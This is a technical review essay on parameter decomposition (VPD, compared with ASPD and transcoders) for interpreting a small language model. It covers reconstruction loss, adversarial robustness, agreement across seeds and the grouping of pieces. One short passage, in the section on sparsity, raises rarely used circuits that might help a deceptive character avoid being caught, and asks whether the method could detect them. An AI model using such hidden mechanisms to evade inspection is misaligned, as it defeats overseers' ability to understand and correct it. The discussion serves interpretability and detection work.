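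The argument is sound as far as it goes, and the layer 1 result is a striking example. But the evidence comes from a few short prompts in one small model, and the group did not run adversarial masks on anyone else's circuit. There are also differences that could make earlier circuits sturdier than these small graphs:

- Earlier studies that learned masks generally did so for a whole set of texts. A mask that has to work on hundreds of sentences has less room for shortcuts than one fitted to a single sentence, where evenly spread attention happened to be good enough.
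- Many studies replace a removed part with its average activation, or with its activation on another text, instead of zero. The remaining parts then work in conditions closer to normal.
- Those studies mostly removed whole heads, neurons or individual weights. The number of such parts that a robust circuit needs could be larger or smaller than the number of rank-one pieces.

Earlier work therefore likely undercounted the parts involved, but the size of the undercount is unknown. The obvious experiment is to take a published circuit, such as the one for choosing between Mary and John, and search for damaging combinations among the parts it leaves out.

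Small circuits may also be a good answer to a different question. Someone who asks why the model chose "her" over "his" wants to know which pieces carried the gender, and four of the six are a fair answer. They are nearly the same pieces that have the largest attributions in the robust graph, and removing one of them from the full model reverses the choice. The other 144 pieces don't make that answer wrong, since many of them may be included only because an adversary working on a single prompt could otherwise combine their absences in a way that never occurs in practice.

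Bushnaq and colleagues partly accept this reasoning when they discuss how robust a decomposition needs to be. They have no settled answer, but they suggest considering which combinations of pieces somebody might realistically remove, and on which texts. If a description fails only for very rare combinations, they think it is usually worth accepting because it is short. By that standard, a failure under adversarial masking disqualifies a small graph only if the damaging combinations can be shown to matter.

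They have shown something close to that for layer 1 attention in the bracket example. Causal-importance masking wrongly predicts the effect of removing a layer's output pieces at one position, which is an ordinary experiment. A small circuit is therefore a reasonable account of what carried the information, but a poor guide to what else one can safely remove.

In practice, the explanations that come with the large graphs are not much longer. Bushnaq and colleagues don't try to understand the whole 150-piece graph, and the two pathways they describe in it involve about ten pieces. So far, the robust graph is useful mostly for showing how much remains to be explained.

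The difference should matter more when researchers combine explanations, which is the main reason for the strict rule. The six pieces for "princess" and the six for "prince" each work alone, but on the princess prompt the first set produces "her" and the second produces "his". Running both prompts on all twelve pieces would be an easy test of whether small graphs can be combined, but the group doesn't report trying it.

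## How much of the model's behaviour stays unexplained?

The 150-piece graph for "her" describes one prediction on one short prompt, and it misses some of the computation. For the model as a whole, "unexplained" can mean three things. The pieces marked as needed may fail to reproduce the model's output. The output may change when someone alters pieces marked as unneeded. Researchers may also not understand what the pieces compute, even when the pieces reproduce the output well.

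### What the needed pieces fail to reproduce

Bushnaq and colleagues ran their 67-million-parameter model in several ways on text it had not been trained on. The table gives the cross-entropy loss for each. Every row except the first leaves out the remainders, the parts of the weight matrices that the pieces don't cover. Perplexity is e to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 15 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.

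| How the model runs | Loss | Perplexity | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 15.0 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 15.2 | 82.4% |
| Stochastic masking | 2.84 | 17.1 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with causal importance above 0 | 2.94 | 18.9 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with causal importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 19.1 | 11.3% |
| Causal-importance masking | 2.99 | 19.9 | 9.4% |
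| Only pieces with causal importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 20.5 | 8.0% |

With every piece on, the loss is almost the same as the original model's, so leaving out the remainders does little harm. Switching off all the pieces marked as unneeded does more harm, raising the loss from 2.72 to 2.94 and perplexity from about 15 to 19. The true next token then gets about 21 percent less probability, on a geometric average, than it gets from the original model.

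If the unneeded pieces did nothing, switching them off would not change the loss. Stochastic masking leaves them at half strength on average, which may be why its loss falls between the other two losses.

The training penalties may be one reason for the gap. At the end of training, the penalties on importance and frequent use together added about 0.22 to the total that training minimises. With 205 needed pieces per position, each piece added roughly 0.001. Marking a piece as needed therefore generally lowers the total only if removing that piece would worsen the reconstruction by more than about a thousandth of a nat. A couple of hundred contributions of that size would be enough to produce a gap like this one. The missing behaviour could be many tiny effects, though a few larger mechanisms that the decomposition missed would produce the same average. Checking whether the extra loss is concentrated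 on particular kinds of text could distinguish these explanations, but the group doesn't report this.

Cross-entropy loss can also understate how much the predictions have changed. Suppose the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.6 and "his" 0.4, a masked model gives the reverse, and each word is correct half the time. The two models then have the same loss, but the KL divergence between them is 0.08. Something similar seems to happen with stochastic masking, which raises the loss by 0.13 nats. In a separate evaluation, the masked model's KL divergence from the original was 0.24, even though that evaluation masked only a random selection of the matrices.

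The group also compared text generated under each kind of masking and judged it similar to the original model's in most cases.

### Pretraining compute recovered

The last column of the table shows how far through its training the original model was when it had the same loss. A value of 11.8 percent means the model running on only its needed pieces predicts about as well as the original did after 11,800 of its 100,000 training steps.

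This is the same result as the rise of 0.23 nats. It looks much worse because language models improve quickly at first and then very slowly. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would have a loss of 10.83 nats, and the needed pieces preserve 97 percent of the original model's improvement over that. The last 0.01 nats of improvement took more than a sixth of the training, so the model recovers only 82 percent of the compute even with every piece on.

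The compute figure is useful because a model may learn its subtler abilities late, when they barely affect the average loss. But two models with the same loss need not have the same abilities. The masked model may have kept some abilities that the partly trained model had not yet learned, and lost others that the partly trained model already had. The comparison also slightly favours the decomposition, because the original model's learning rate fell gradually over the full run. A model trained for only 12 percent as long, with its learning rate lowered by the end, would probably have a loss below 2.94.

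Bushnaq and colleagues say their results compare favourably with the only other published figure they know of. They report that a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents recovered 10 percent of the pretraining compute when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. Their own decomposition covers all the attention and MLP matrices and recovers 8 to 27 percent.

This comparison is loose for several reasons:

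- The 27 percent comes from stochastic masking, which leaves most of the unneeded pieces partly on. An autoencoder uses only its active latents, so the closer comparison is with the rows that use only needed pieces, at 8 to 12 percent.
- The percentage depends on the shape of each model's training curve. Bushnaq and colleagues note that the comparison assumes that both models made similarly efficient use of their training compute, which may not be true.
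- GPT-4 is a far more capable model, and the behaviour that an explanation has to capture is correspondingly more complicated.

The figures therefore don't show that parameter decomposition captures more of a model than an autoencoder does.

### A closer comparison with transcoders

A fairer test compares transcoders and VPD on the same target model. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs with transcoders, both per-layer and cross-layer, then with the needed VPD pieces, and measured how much the loss rose in each case.

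Active parts are hard to count fairly because VPD uses two matrices per MLP, while one cross-layer latent may write to all four layers. The group therefore counted in three ways: active parts per matrix or transcoder, active parts involved in reconstructing each MLP's output, and the total number of parameters in use. With each way of counting, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did at the same count.

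However, these transcoders were trained to match the output of each MLP, whereas VPD was trained to match the model's final predictions, which the test measures. Bushnaq and colleagues say this makes the comparison "arguably" somewhat unfair. They also trained the transcoders on 500 million tokens, compared with about 13 billion for VPD, and don't say whether longer training would have helped.

They then trained new transcoders on the final predictions, and VPD's lead disappeared. The results depended heavily on what each transcoder received as input. In an "error-propagating" run, each transcoder receives activations that already contain errors from earlier transcoders. In a "clean-input" run, each receives the original model's activations. A "single-layer" run replaces one MLP at a time. The table shows the rise in loss, in nats, for per-layer transcoders and VPD.

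| Method | Error-propagating test | Clean-input test | Single-layer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained with error-propagating inputs | As low as 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2 | Not stated |
| Transcoders trained with clean inputs | 2.9 to 3.5 | As low as 0.18 | Not stated |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.56 to 0.99 | Not stated | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

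Transcoders can raise the loss less than VPD does when the test matches their training. In the clean-input test, for example, transcoders with 16 active latents raised the loss by 0.23, while VPD raised it by 0.42. But transcoders do badly when the inputs change. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a transcoder trained with error-propagating inputs learns to correct the errors of earlier transcoders as well as to imitate its own MLP. They think VPD's loss is higher in some tests because VPD describes the original computation without such corrections.

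That reading is plausible, and stability across the tests is an advantage. But VPD's training masked random selections of matrices, so it covered many mixtures of original and altered layers, while each of these transcoders was trained on only one arrangement. Training a transcoder on a random mixture of arrangements would show how much of the difference comes from the training conditions and how much from decomposing weights.

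With VPD, keeping only the needed pieces in all 24 matrices raises the loss by 0.23 nats, yet in this comparison, doing so in the MLPs alone raises it by 0.32 to 0.42. This is puzzling because we would expect replacing fewer matrices to raise the loss less. Bushnaq and colleagues don't explain the difference, so comparing figures within each experiment is safer than comparing them between experiments.

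### Altering the unneeded pieces

The losses so far come from switching the unneeded pieces off together or weakening them at random. An adversarial search tries to find the most damaging combination. Bushnaq and colleagues ran it on a batch of 128 passages of 512 tokens, adjusting one value per piece and applying that value across the whole batch. The last column converts the KL divergence into the share of the original model's probability that the masked model keeps, on a geometric average, for the tokens the original predicts.

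| Search steps | KL divergence from the original | Share of the original probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 44% |
| 40 | 1.35 | 26% |
| 80 | 3.84 | 2% |
| 160 | 25.3 | Practically zero |
| 320 | 40.2 | Practically zero |

A model that gave every token equal probability would have a KL divergence of roughly 8. After 160 steps, the masked model does far worse than that because it confidently predicts the wrong tokens. The masking changes only the pieces that the decomposition marks as removable and leaves every needed piece on.

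Bushnaq and colleagues describe the decomposition as somewhat robust to about 20 steps and "clearly not at all robust" to 160 or more. Even at 20 steps, they were surprised that the generated text made any sense.

Adversarial training did help. In an otherwise identical run without it, the loss was much higher when the masks removed most of the unneeded pieces. But the adversary used in training was fairly weak. By the end of training, its masks produced a KL divergence of only 0.57, while a fresh search during evaluation found masks that produced 0.93.

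### How much robustness is enough?

Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because an unrestricted adversary can exploit the noise from circuits that a text doesn't use. But this may not excuse the failures in the table, because they share the adversary's choices across the batch to prevent that exploitation.

We can estimate how well sharing should work using the earlier example of 10,000 unneeded pieces that each raise or lower a token's score by one unit. At a single position, an adversary could raise the score by 5,000 units. If it must use the same masks at all 65,536 positions in the batch, and each piece's effect is randomly up or down at each position, it can raise the score by at most about 16 units on average. Random masks typically shift the score by more than that at any one position.

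Independent noise would therefore give a shared adversary little advantage over random masks, but in the real model the advantage is very large. This suggests that the longer searches find faults that many texts share. The calculation is crude, because real interference isn't fully independent between positions and later layers can amplify it. Applying the masks found on one batch to new text would be a simple check, but the group doesn't report doing this. If the damage carried over, it would have to come from shared faults.

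Some of the damage may come from a test that is stricter than it needs to be. VPD lets each rank-one piece have its own mask, even if several pieces together form one mechanism, so an adversary can remove part of a mechanism and leave the rest. If the cancelling pieces B and C from the first section had to share a mask, for example, they would always cancel. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much this matters in practice, and suggest that a later method could group the pieces during training instead of afterwards.

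The paper leaves open how much robustness is enough for explanations of single texts to add up to an explanation of the model, and whether this decomposition has it. The most important masks to test are probably those that keep a text's own needed pieces together with the pieces needed on other texts, because combining explanations requires being able to run the text on both. The loss is 2.94 with only a text's own needed pieces and 2.72 with all the pieces. If one added the pieces needed on 10, then 100, then 1,000 other texts, the loss should stay in or near this range. A large rise along the way would mean that the explanations interfere with each other.

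The stochastic result of 2.84 is encouraging, but random masks weaken pieces independently. The pieces needed on another text work together as whole mechanisms, and Bushnaq and colleagues suggest directing future adversaries at these combinations. They expect substantially more robustness is achievable, partly because their current search is fairly primitive.

### Computation that nobody has interpreted

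Even a perfect score on all these tests would show only that the pieces are the right ones to study, not what they do. Bushnaq and colleagues studied three attention behaviours in one layer, a few predictions on short prompts, and a group of pieces that handle emoticons. They say these are a small number of the model's behaviours and that even these need deeper study. To cover more, they plan to automate the tracing of pathways.

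Their attribution graphs also omit the rule by which each piece's activation follows from those of earlier pieces.

This rule is fairly simple for the query, key, value and MLP up matrices. Their inputs come from the residual stream, so each activation is a weighted sum of earlier pieces' outputs, apart from a step that rescales the vector. The attention output and MLP down matrices are harder because a nonlinear step comes just before them. In an MLP, every piece in the down matrix takes input from up to 3,072 neurons, and each neuron may depend on many pieces in the up matrix.

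We can't say what one piece contributes to a neuron's output without knowing which other pieces are active. Suppose a neuron passes on positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, which is close to what this model's neurons do. One piece adds 2 to its input and another adds −3. The first piece alone gives an output of 2, but the two together give 0. With hundreds of pieces writing to the same neurons, the rule could become impossibly complicated.

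Bushnaq and colleagues give a reason to hope that unrelated circuits interact little. If an MLP contains one circuit that looks up the city of the Eiffel Tower and another that does arithmetic with months, interference between them would produce wrong answers, so training should keep such circuits from interacting. Bushnaq and colleagues also speculate that VPD favours pieces that interact little, because it is hard to make many pieces removable in any combination if they all affect one another.

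They checked this with a rough measure for pairs of pieces in an up matrix. For pieces c and d, it multiplies two overlaps:

weight overlap = Σ |u_c| |u_d| / Σ u_c², summed over neurons,

activation overlap = Σ |g_c a_c| |g_d a_d| / Σ (g_c a_c)², summed over token positions.

Here u is the amount a piece writes to a neuron, g is the piece's causal importance and a is its activation. The product is large if pieces c and d write to the same neurons and both are causally important at the same positions. A piece's score with itself is always 1.

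Suppose c writes 2 to one neuron and 1 to a second, while d writes 1 to the second and 2 to a third. The weight overlap is 0.2. If the model needs c at ten positions and d at two of those ten, each with an activation of 1 every time, the activation overlap is 0.2 and the interaction is 0.04. If we start from d instead, the activation overlap is 1 and the interaction is 0.2. The measure is asymmetric because the model needs c everywhere it needs d, and at eight other positions too.

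In layer 0, most interactions were much smaller than 1. Many of the large ones were between pieces that the clustering procedure had placed in the same component, or involved a small set of pieces that interact with almost everything. Both patterns would make the MLP easier to describe, because one could study each component separately and treat the few widely interacting pieces as special cases.

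But many small interactions can add up. If a piece has an interaction of 0.01 with each of 1,000 others, those interactions may together affect its neurons more than the piece itself does. The measure also doesn't show whether an interaction changes the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues call the measure crude and their investigation very preliminary. They have no comparable measure for the nonlinear step in attention.

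Layer 1 had particularly many interactions, which Bushnaq and colleagues say may be another sign that its decomposition is "somewhat pathological". If training merged mechanisms there, we would expect more interactions, because a merged piece would be in use more often and write to more neurons. Merging could also explain the layer's low count of live pieces. This matters for the attention results too, since all three behaviours the group studied closely are in layer 1. The interaction measure covers only the MLP, so it doesn't show that the attention pieces are faulty, but studying another layer would be a useful check.

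### Sparse enough to explain?

VPD depends on the model needing only a few of its pieces at a time. The reader who worried about circuits that are always in use also doubted whether transformers are sparse enough in general, but thought that small ones might still have satisfying sparse explanations, because the world their training text describes probably does too.

According to the reply, VPD can find pieces that the model uses almost everywhere, such as the pair behind previous-token attention, but nobody knows whether the method could in practice separate two circuits that are both in use much of the time. The reply did not address the broader question of how sparse transformers are.

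At an average position, this model needs about 2 percent of its live pieces to come within 0.23 nats of its original loss, so most of its predictive ability has a sparse description. The rest may consist of thousands of tiny contributions that vary from text to text, in which case it would have no sparse description. Training decompositions with progressively weaker penalties on importance would test this. If halving the 0.23-nat gap took twice as many pieces, a somewhat longer description would be enough, but if it took fifty times as many, the remaining behaviour would be dense.

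Rarely used mechanisms are a separate problem. The reader suggested that the circuits most worth finding might include those that help a deceptive character avoid being caught. The model might use these on only one token in 10,000 during its initial training on text, but much more often after later training if they were causing real deception.

VPD should still be able to find a mechanism that rare. The mechanism would have come up about 1.3 million times during training, or about three times per batch. Its penalty per use would also be smaller, since a piece needed at three positions in a batch adds about 0.0004 to the loss for each use, compared with about 0.0017 for a piece needed at every position.

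A mechanism used at one token in 10 million would be much harder to find. It would appear about 1,300 times in the whole run, or once every 300 steps. Even if VPD isolated it perfectly, its average causal importance would be below one in a million, so the group would count it as dead. If the training text never triggered a mechanism, the reconstruction losses would not keep its weights together, so they could end up in the remainder or scattered among unrelated pieces.

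## Are the pieces the model's own, or products of the method?

### A piece for every text

A decomposition can reproduce a model's output perfectly with pieces unrelated to how the model works. An extreme case is the lookup table from the first section. Bushnaq and colleagues give every training text its own made-up piece, then add one more so that the pieces sum to the model's weights.

If the test is weak, such a table can even beat a correct decomposition. Take the matrix W = 2e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ again, with the inputs (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). The lookup table has one piece per input and a balancing piece:

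L₁ = 2e₁e₁ᵀ, L₂ = e₂e₂ᵀ, L₃ = ½(2e₁ + e₂)(e₁ + e₂)ᵀ, D = −L₃.

On the input (1,1), L₃ alone gives the correct output, (2,1), while the natural decomposition needs both its pieces. On (1,0), L₃ outputs (1, ½) and D outputs (−1, −½), which cancel. If a test removes D but keeps L₃, the total is (3, ½) instead of (2,0). The table shows how many pieces count as needed.

| Input | Natural pieces | Lookup table, unneeded pieces all off | Lookup table, unneeded pieces in any combination |
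|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (1,1) | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 3.33 |

So training would favor the lookup table if it only ever switched off all the unneeded pieces together, but it favors the natural pieces by a wide margin when it can switch off any combination of them.

The decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model can't be a literal lookup table, because it has fewer than 39,000 pieces, training used about 26 million passages, and the reported losses come from text outside the training data. It is harder to rule out that some pieces are partly inventions of the method, specialised for certain kinds of text, because the model meets the strict rule only approximately. Each needed piece adds about 0.001 to the total that training minimises. If one specialised piece could replace three general ones on some kind of text, the penalty there would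 fall by about 0.002. The change would lower the total as long as the average reduction in the penalty exceeded the damage that the masks used in training happened to reveal, and long adversarial searches do find damage that training missed.

### Room for more pieces

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders have a version of this problem called feature splitting. With a larger dictionary, they tend to replace one broad latent with several narrow ones, because this lowers the error for the same number of active latents. The number of latents then depends on how many the researchers allowed.

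Bushnaq and colleagues argue that VPD should resist splitting a mechanism into too many pieces. Suppose a mechanism really consists of two pieces, and training replaces them with many specialised ones, each aligned with a different activation vector from the training data. Only one specialised piece would have to count as needed at a time, but random or adversarial masks would leave many of the others partly on, so the output would be too large and point in the wrong direction.

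The argument was tested by running VPD with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the main allowance of 38,912 subcomponents. All four runs ended with 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents alive, about a third of the allowance in the smallest run and about 4 percent in the largest. Reconstruction and the number of active subcomponents also stayed about the same. By comparison, transcoders with dictionaries of roughly 4,000 and 32,000 latents used nearly every latent.

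The main decomposition is one of these four runs, and its count here differs from the earlier 9,972 because the group counted differently. The comparison still holds if the group counted all four runs the same way.

This is good evidence that the allowance doesn't determine the number of pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern in every model they have decomposed with VPD or SPD, including toy models where they knew the right answer. The model's structure or the strength of the penalties could set the count instead. Even with a stable count, the runs may have found different pieces.

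### The same model, decomposed five times

Training a decomposition starts from random values set by a seed. If the pieces belong to the model, runs with different seeds should produce similar ones. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with five seeds and otherwise identical settings, and did the same for several kinds of transcoder.

The comparison between runs uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. It matches each piece in one run with the most similar piece in another run, then averages the similarities of these matches. For whole rank-one pieces, the similarity is the product of the similarities of the read and write directions, so a high score requires both to match.

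| Compared across seeds | Average best match |
|---|---|
| VPD read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD write directions | 0.48 |
| Whole VPD pieces | 0.28 |
| VPD components (grouped pieces) | 0.32 |
| Untrained VPD read or write directions | 0.13 |
| Untrained whole VPD pieces | 0.01 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained end to end | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained end to end | 0.35 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained layerwise | 0.81 |
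| Cross-layer transcoders, trained layerwise | 0.61 |

VPD is far above the untrained baseline, so the runs agree to some extent. But 0.28 is low for pieces that are supposed to be the model's mechanisms. The group reports only the average, which could mean that a quarter of the pieces reappear almost exactly and the rest don't reappear at all, or that nearly all of them reappear in only a loosely similar form. It would help to know whether the frequently used pieces, such as the pair behind previous-token attention, reappear in every run.

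Comparing against an untrained baseline also favours VPD. Training pulls all the pieces towards directions that the model's activations use, so two unrelated trained pieces would probably match better than two random ones.

The pieces can still be right when agreement is low. As an earlier section explained, VPD can't choose between pairs of pieces that add up to W if every input needs both pieces of either pair. One seed could then find the natural pair, and another could find a pair that reads the directions (1,1) and (1,−1). The best matches for the two natural pieces would score 0.63 and 0.32, an average of 0.47, although each pair as a whole does exactly what W does.

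If the runs disagreed mainly because they divide the same mechanisms differently, grouping related pieces into components should remove much of the disagreement, because the groups would cover the same part of the weights. However, the components' score is 0.32, barely higher than the 0.28 for single pieces. The grouping may be poor because its main setting is untuned, but the result gives little support to this explanation.

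Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these figures. They suspect that networks are easy to train partly because many different settings of the weights work well, and that there may likewise be a range of equally good decompositions. They would rather have a faithful decomposition than a repeatable one. That preference is reasonable, but it weakens statements about individual pieces. If there is such a range, "the model has a piece that detects linking verbs" would mean only that one of many acceptable decompositions has it.

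The layerwise transcoders are much more repeatable than VPD, while the end-to-end ones, whose training is closer to VPD's, are about as repeatable as VPD or somewhat less so. This suggests that much of the variation comes from judging the pieces only by the model's final output, which leaves more freedom in how the layers produce it. Training VPD to match the model's internal activations as well could test this. The group trained such a version, and its error in internal activations was 0.33, compared with 0.41 for ordinary VPD, but they don't report its agreement across seeds. They don't use this version by default because part of any internal activation is noise from superposition that doesn't affect the model's output, and a perfect match would reproduce that noise too.

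Agreement between runs seems higher on narrow tasks. For example, Vigouroux and Sharkey studied two Python prompts and found that 69 of 77 pieces had a strong match in another run. Their runs differed in data, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

The seed results also weaken a second check on feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues counted how many pieces in a small decomposition had more than one match in a larger one, where a match meant a cosine similarity above 0.5 between write directions. For per-layer transcoders, 57 percent of the latents in the smaller dictionary had several matches. For VPD, comparing a run with half the allowance to one with four times the allowance, only 2.7 percent of the pieces in the smaller run did. The VPD figure is weaker evidence against splitting than it looks, because the average best match between write directions in two ordinary VPD runs is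 only 0.48. Many pieces therefore probably have no match above 0.5, which would keep the figure low whether or not pieces split. The share of pieces with exactly one match would be more informative.

### Random masks alone

The choice of masks could also affect which pieces VPD finds. In the run mentioned earlier, which used no adversarial masks, the loss was much higher when r was small, meaning that the masks removed most of the unneeded pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues show this in a chart but don't state the values.

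Random masks may leave this gap because their effects average out over many pieces. Suppose, for example, that 100 unneeded pieces each supply 1 percent of some signal. Random masks keep half of each piece on average, and with this many pieces the total nearly always falls between 44 and 56 percent of the full signal. A decomposition trained only on random masks can therefore rely on about half the signal being present, even though the signal vanishes if r is zero for every piece. Adversarial training penalizes this reliance because the search can lower all 100 masks together.

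So the random-only decomposition had probably marked as unneeded some pieces that the model used collectively. The comparison doesn't show whether the two runs produced different pieces or only scored them differently. To find out, the pieces of the two runs could be matched, as in the seed experiment, and their agreement compared with the agreement between ordinary seeds.

### What the penalties decide

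Even a perfect test of removability would not fully determine how to divide a model into pieces. As described in the first section, two pieces that write in the same direction can be merged into one if no input needs both. Either version passes the strict test, and only the frequency penalty favours keeping the pieces separate.

For a language model, this is the difference between one piece for linking verbs in general and separate pieces for "is" and "seems". If the activations for the two words differ enough, the model's output gives no reason to prefer either description. The strict rule blocks splits whose parts interfere with each other, but not this kind. The capacity test doesn't rule it out either, because it varied the number of pieces allowed and not the penalty that encourages splitting.

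Leaving out the frequency penalty also affects which pieces VPD finds. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network that fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers only 21 neurons wide and uses one circuit at a time. The circuits come in groups of eight that share the same source or target neurons, and the sum of a group still has rank one. Without the frequency penalty, nothing in VPD would favor using more than eight pieces for the 64 circuits. The penalty should make VPD separate them, but it could also break up a mechanism that is better left whole. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend starting with a frequency penalty half as strong as the importance penalty and adjusting it if problems appear. Plotting the number of live pieces against the strength of the frequency penalty would show whether the count is stable over some range, as it is for the allowance.

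The difficulty comes from what "simple" means. Researchers want a short description of the computation, including its nonlinear steps. VPD looks for a short description of the weights the model uses on a given text, which Bushnaq and colleagues call a proxy. The rank restriction can limit complexity, but it can also hide it, because even rank-one pieces interact at MLP neurons, as described in the previous section.

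The cut-off for causal importance also affects what the pieces look like. When Cao and colleagues ignored importance scores of 0.1 or less, the judge's success at finding the odd one out among VPD pieces in GPT-2 Small rose from 37 to 53 percent. The same cut-off barely helped in Gemma-2-2B (20 to 22 percent) or Qwen-3-8B (22 to 26 percent), so including the low importance scores doesn't explain the poor results there.

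### Can activations settle the choice?

Cao and colleagues argue that a parameter decomposition isn't unique unless the model's internal activations constrain it, because one can't tell from the weights alone which pieces correspond to mechanisms the model uses. They therefore tie ASPD's pieces to features in the activations.

The mathematical point is correct, but VPD doesn't use only the weights. It also runs the model on billions of tokens, and its causal importances depend on the activations. The disagreement is over whether this constrains the pieces enough. Cao and colleagues' evidence is that ASPD's pieces do better than VPD's on several measures, two of which bear on this question. They don't test uniqueness by comparing ASPD across seeds.

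One metric measures redundancy. For a pair of pieces, it is the number of distinct tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one fires, averaged over pairs from a sample of 500. The average for VPD was 0.01 in GPT-2 Small, 0.44 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.18 in Qwen-3-8B, while the average for ASPD never exceeded 0.03. At 0.44, many of the VPD pieces in the Gemma matrix fired on much the same tokens. So much overlap is at odds with the aim of separating mechanisms by when they are needed, although two pieces can fire together and still do different things.

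The other test checks whether a piece's output matches the meaning of the text that activates it. It uses a separate sparse autoencoder, trained on the output of the decomposed matrix, to find the feature that each piece affects most. A language model then compares texts that activate the piece with texts that activate the feature, and gives 3 points for similar meanings, 2 for uncertain cases and 1 for different meanings. The table shows how much the average score exceeds that of random pairs.

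| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 1.02 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Transcoder, treated as a parameter decomposition | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| VPD | 0.31 | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| VPD, also trained to match the matrix's output | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Unlike the odd-one-out test, this test measures what a piece does as well as when it fires. VPD's poor scores may again be because its settings didn't suit these models. But the transcoder's scores are a problem for the claim about activations. This transcoder leaves out the part of ASPD's training that ties pieces to features of the residual stream, yet it does about as well as ASPD on all three models. The good scores may therefore come mostly from something the two methods share, such as a simple encoder that uses the activations at one position to switch pieces on.

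Researchers using ASPD must also choose whether to tie the pieces of an MLP matrix to features in the residual stream before the MLP or after it. Cao and colleagues say that the first option describes how a piece acts when a feature is present and the second describes how it writes a feature, and that they didn't systematically compare the two. If the options give different pieces for the same matrix, activations don't determine a single decomposition.

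Cao and colleagues also tested the removability requirement, which ASPD leaves out. Adding a version of it with random masks to the transcoder lowered the judge's success from 54 to 18 percent in GPT-2 Small, from 29 to 24 percent in Gemma-2-2B and from 60 to 22 percent in Qwen-3-8B. Dropping the requirement from the version of VPD that also matches the matrix's output lowered success from 43 to 28 percent in GPT-2 Small but raised it slightly in the other two models. They concede that the requirement prevents feature splitting by design, but doubt whether pieces that are removable in any combination can be obtained in practice.

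Readable pieces and removable pieces may therefore be different things. A transcoder can have a latent for every topic that people recognise even if the model handles several of those topics with the same weights. Forcing the latents to be separately removable would then make them correspond less well to those topics. The added requirement may instead have made training fail. Reporting each version's reconstruction error alongside its readability would help distinguish these two explanations.

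### Grouping the pieces

How pieces are combined into components could also shape the result. The procedure described earlier merges groups when this shortens the description. Bushnaq and colleagues count a piece as in use if its causal importance is above 0.01. At each step they rank the possible merges by the resulting description length and pick one at random, strongly favouring the few that give the shortest. This makes the procedure less likely to get stuck after an early mistake. They continue until everything is in one group, then go back to the point where merging stopped shortening the description.

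The result depends on the setting α, which determines how much it costs to describe a group's contents. For two pieces that the model needs equally often, merging pays if

α < (c / (1 − c)) × ½ log₂k,

where k is the number of groups and c is the share of one piece's uses at which the other is needed too. With 10,000 groups, α = 1 merges two pieces that coincide 14 percent of the time. At α = 7 they have to coincide a little more than half the time, and at α = 60 about 90 percent of the time. Nothing in the model's behaviour fixes α, and the group says it didn't try different values very carefully. Most of their findings don't depend on it, because they rarely used the grouping.

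In an informal write-up, Mayner tested a different part of the procedure, the measure of which pieces belong together. He began with 20 published decompositions of toy models with known mechanisms, and scored each grouping on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Grouping by co-use, meaning how strongly the model needs two pieces at the same positions, scored 0.99. Grouping by whether two pieces change the output in similar ways scored −0.01. When he reduced causal importance to a yes or no, the score for co-use again depended on the cut-off. It was 0.98 with a cut-off of 0.1 but 0.76 with 0.01, the value that Bushnaq and colleagues use by default.

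Co-use also failed on 27 artificial decompositions whose learned scores carried no information about the mechanisms. It scored about zero, while the output-based measure scored 0.36.

For the 67-million-parameter model, nobody knows the right groups, so Mayner measured how well each grouping preserved the model's predictions. He divided the released pieces into 1,024 groups, a number he chose using separate text, and compared grouping by co-use with grouping by two gradient-based measures. He plotted the KL divergence from the original model as the masks kept more or fewer groups, and scored each grouping by the area under the curve. Both gradient measures did worse than co-use on 196 test passages in each of four runs. They also did worse than a control that ignored the direction of a piece's effect on the output.

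The design of this comparison somewhat favours co-use, because training fits the causal importances to the KL divergence after removing pieces, and the test measures that same divergence.

Mayner also tested the groups on two behaviours, closing brackets and choosing possessive pronouns. For the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", removing the groups selected by co-use lowered the log-probability of "her" by 14.2 nats, and those groups alone restored nearly all of it. Removing the groups selected by either gradient measure lowered it by less than 2 nats, and those groups alone restored almost nothing. On average, co-use worked clearly better on both behaviours.

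However, the drop is suspiciously large. A model that gave every token the same probability would put "her" at −10.8 nats, so the removal made the word less likely than under uniform guessing. Removing the co-use groups also did far more harm to unrelated predictions. In the bracket test, it raised the KL divergence on those predictions by about 6 nats more than removing the groups from one of the gradient measures did. For comparison, uniform guessing would give a KL divergence of roughly 8 nats. The co-use groups may include pieces that the model needs almost everywhere. Removing such a group would break the model and restoring it would repair the model, even if the group had nothing to do with pronouns. Mayner concludes that researchers should keep co-use for this decomposition, which is fair given the alternatives he tried. But because removing these groups does so much damage elsewhere,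 they can't yet be considered separate mechanisms for brackets or pronouns.

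## Can the pieces be used to change the model predictably?

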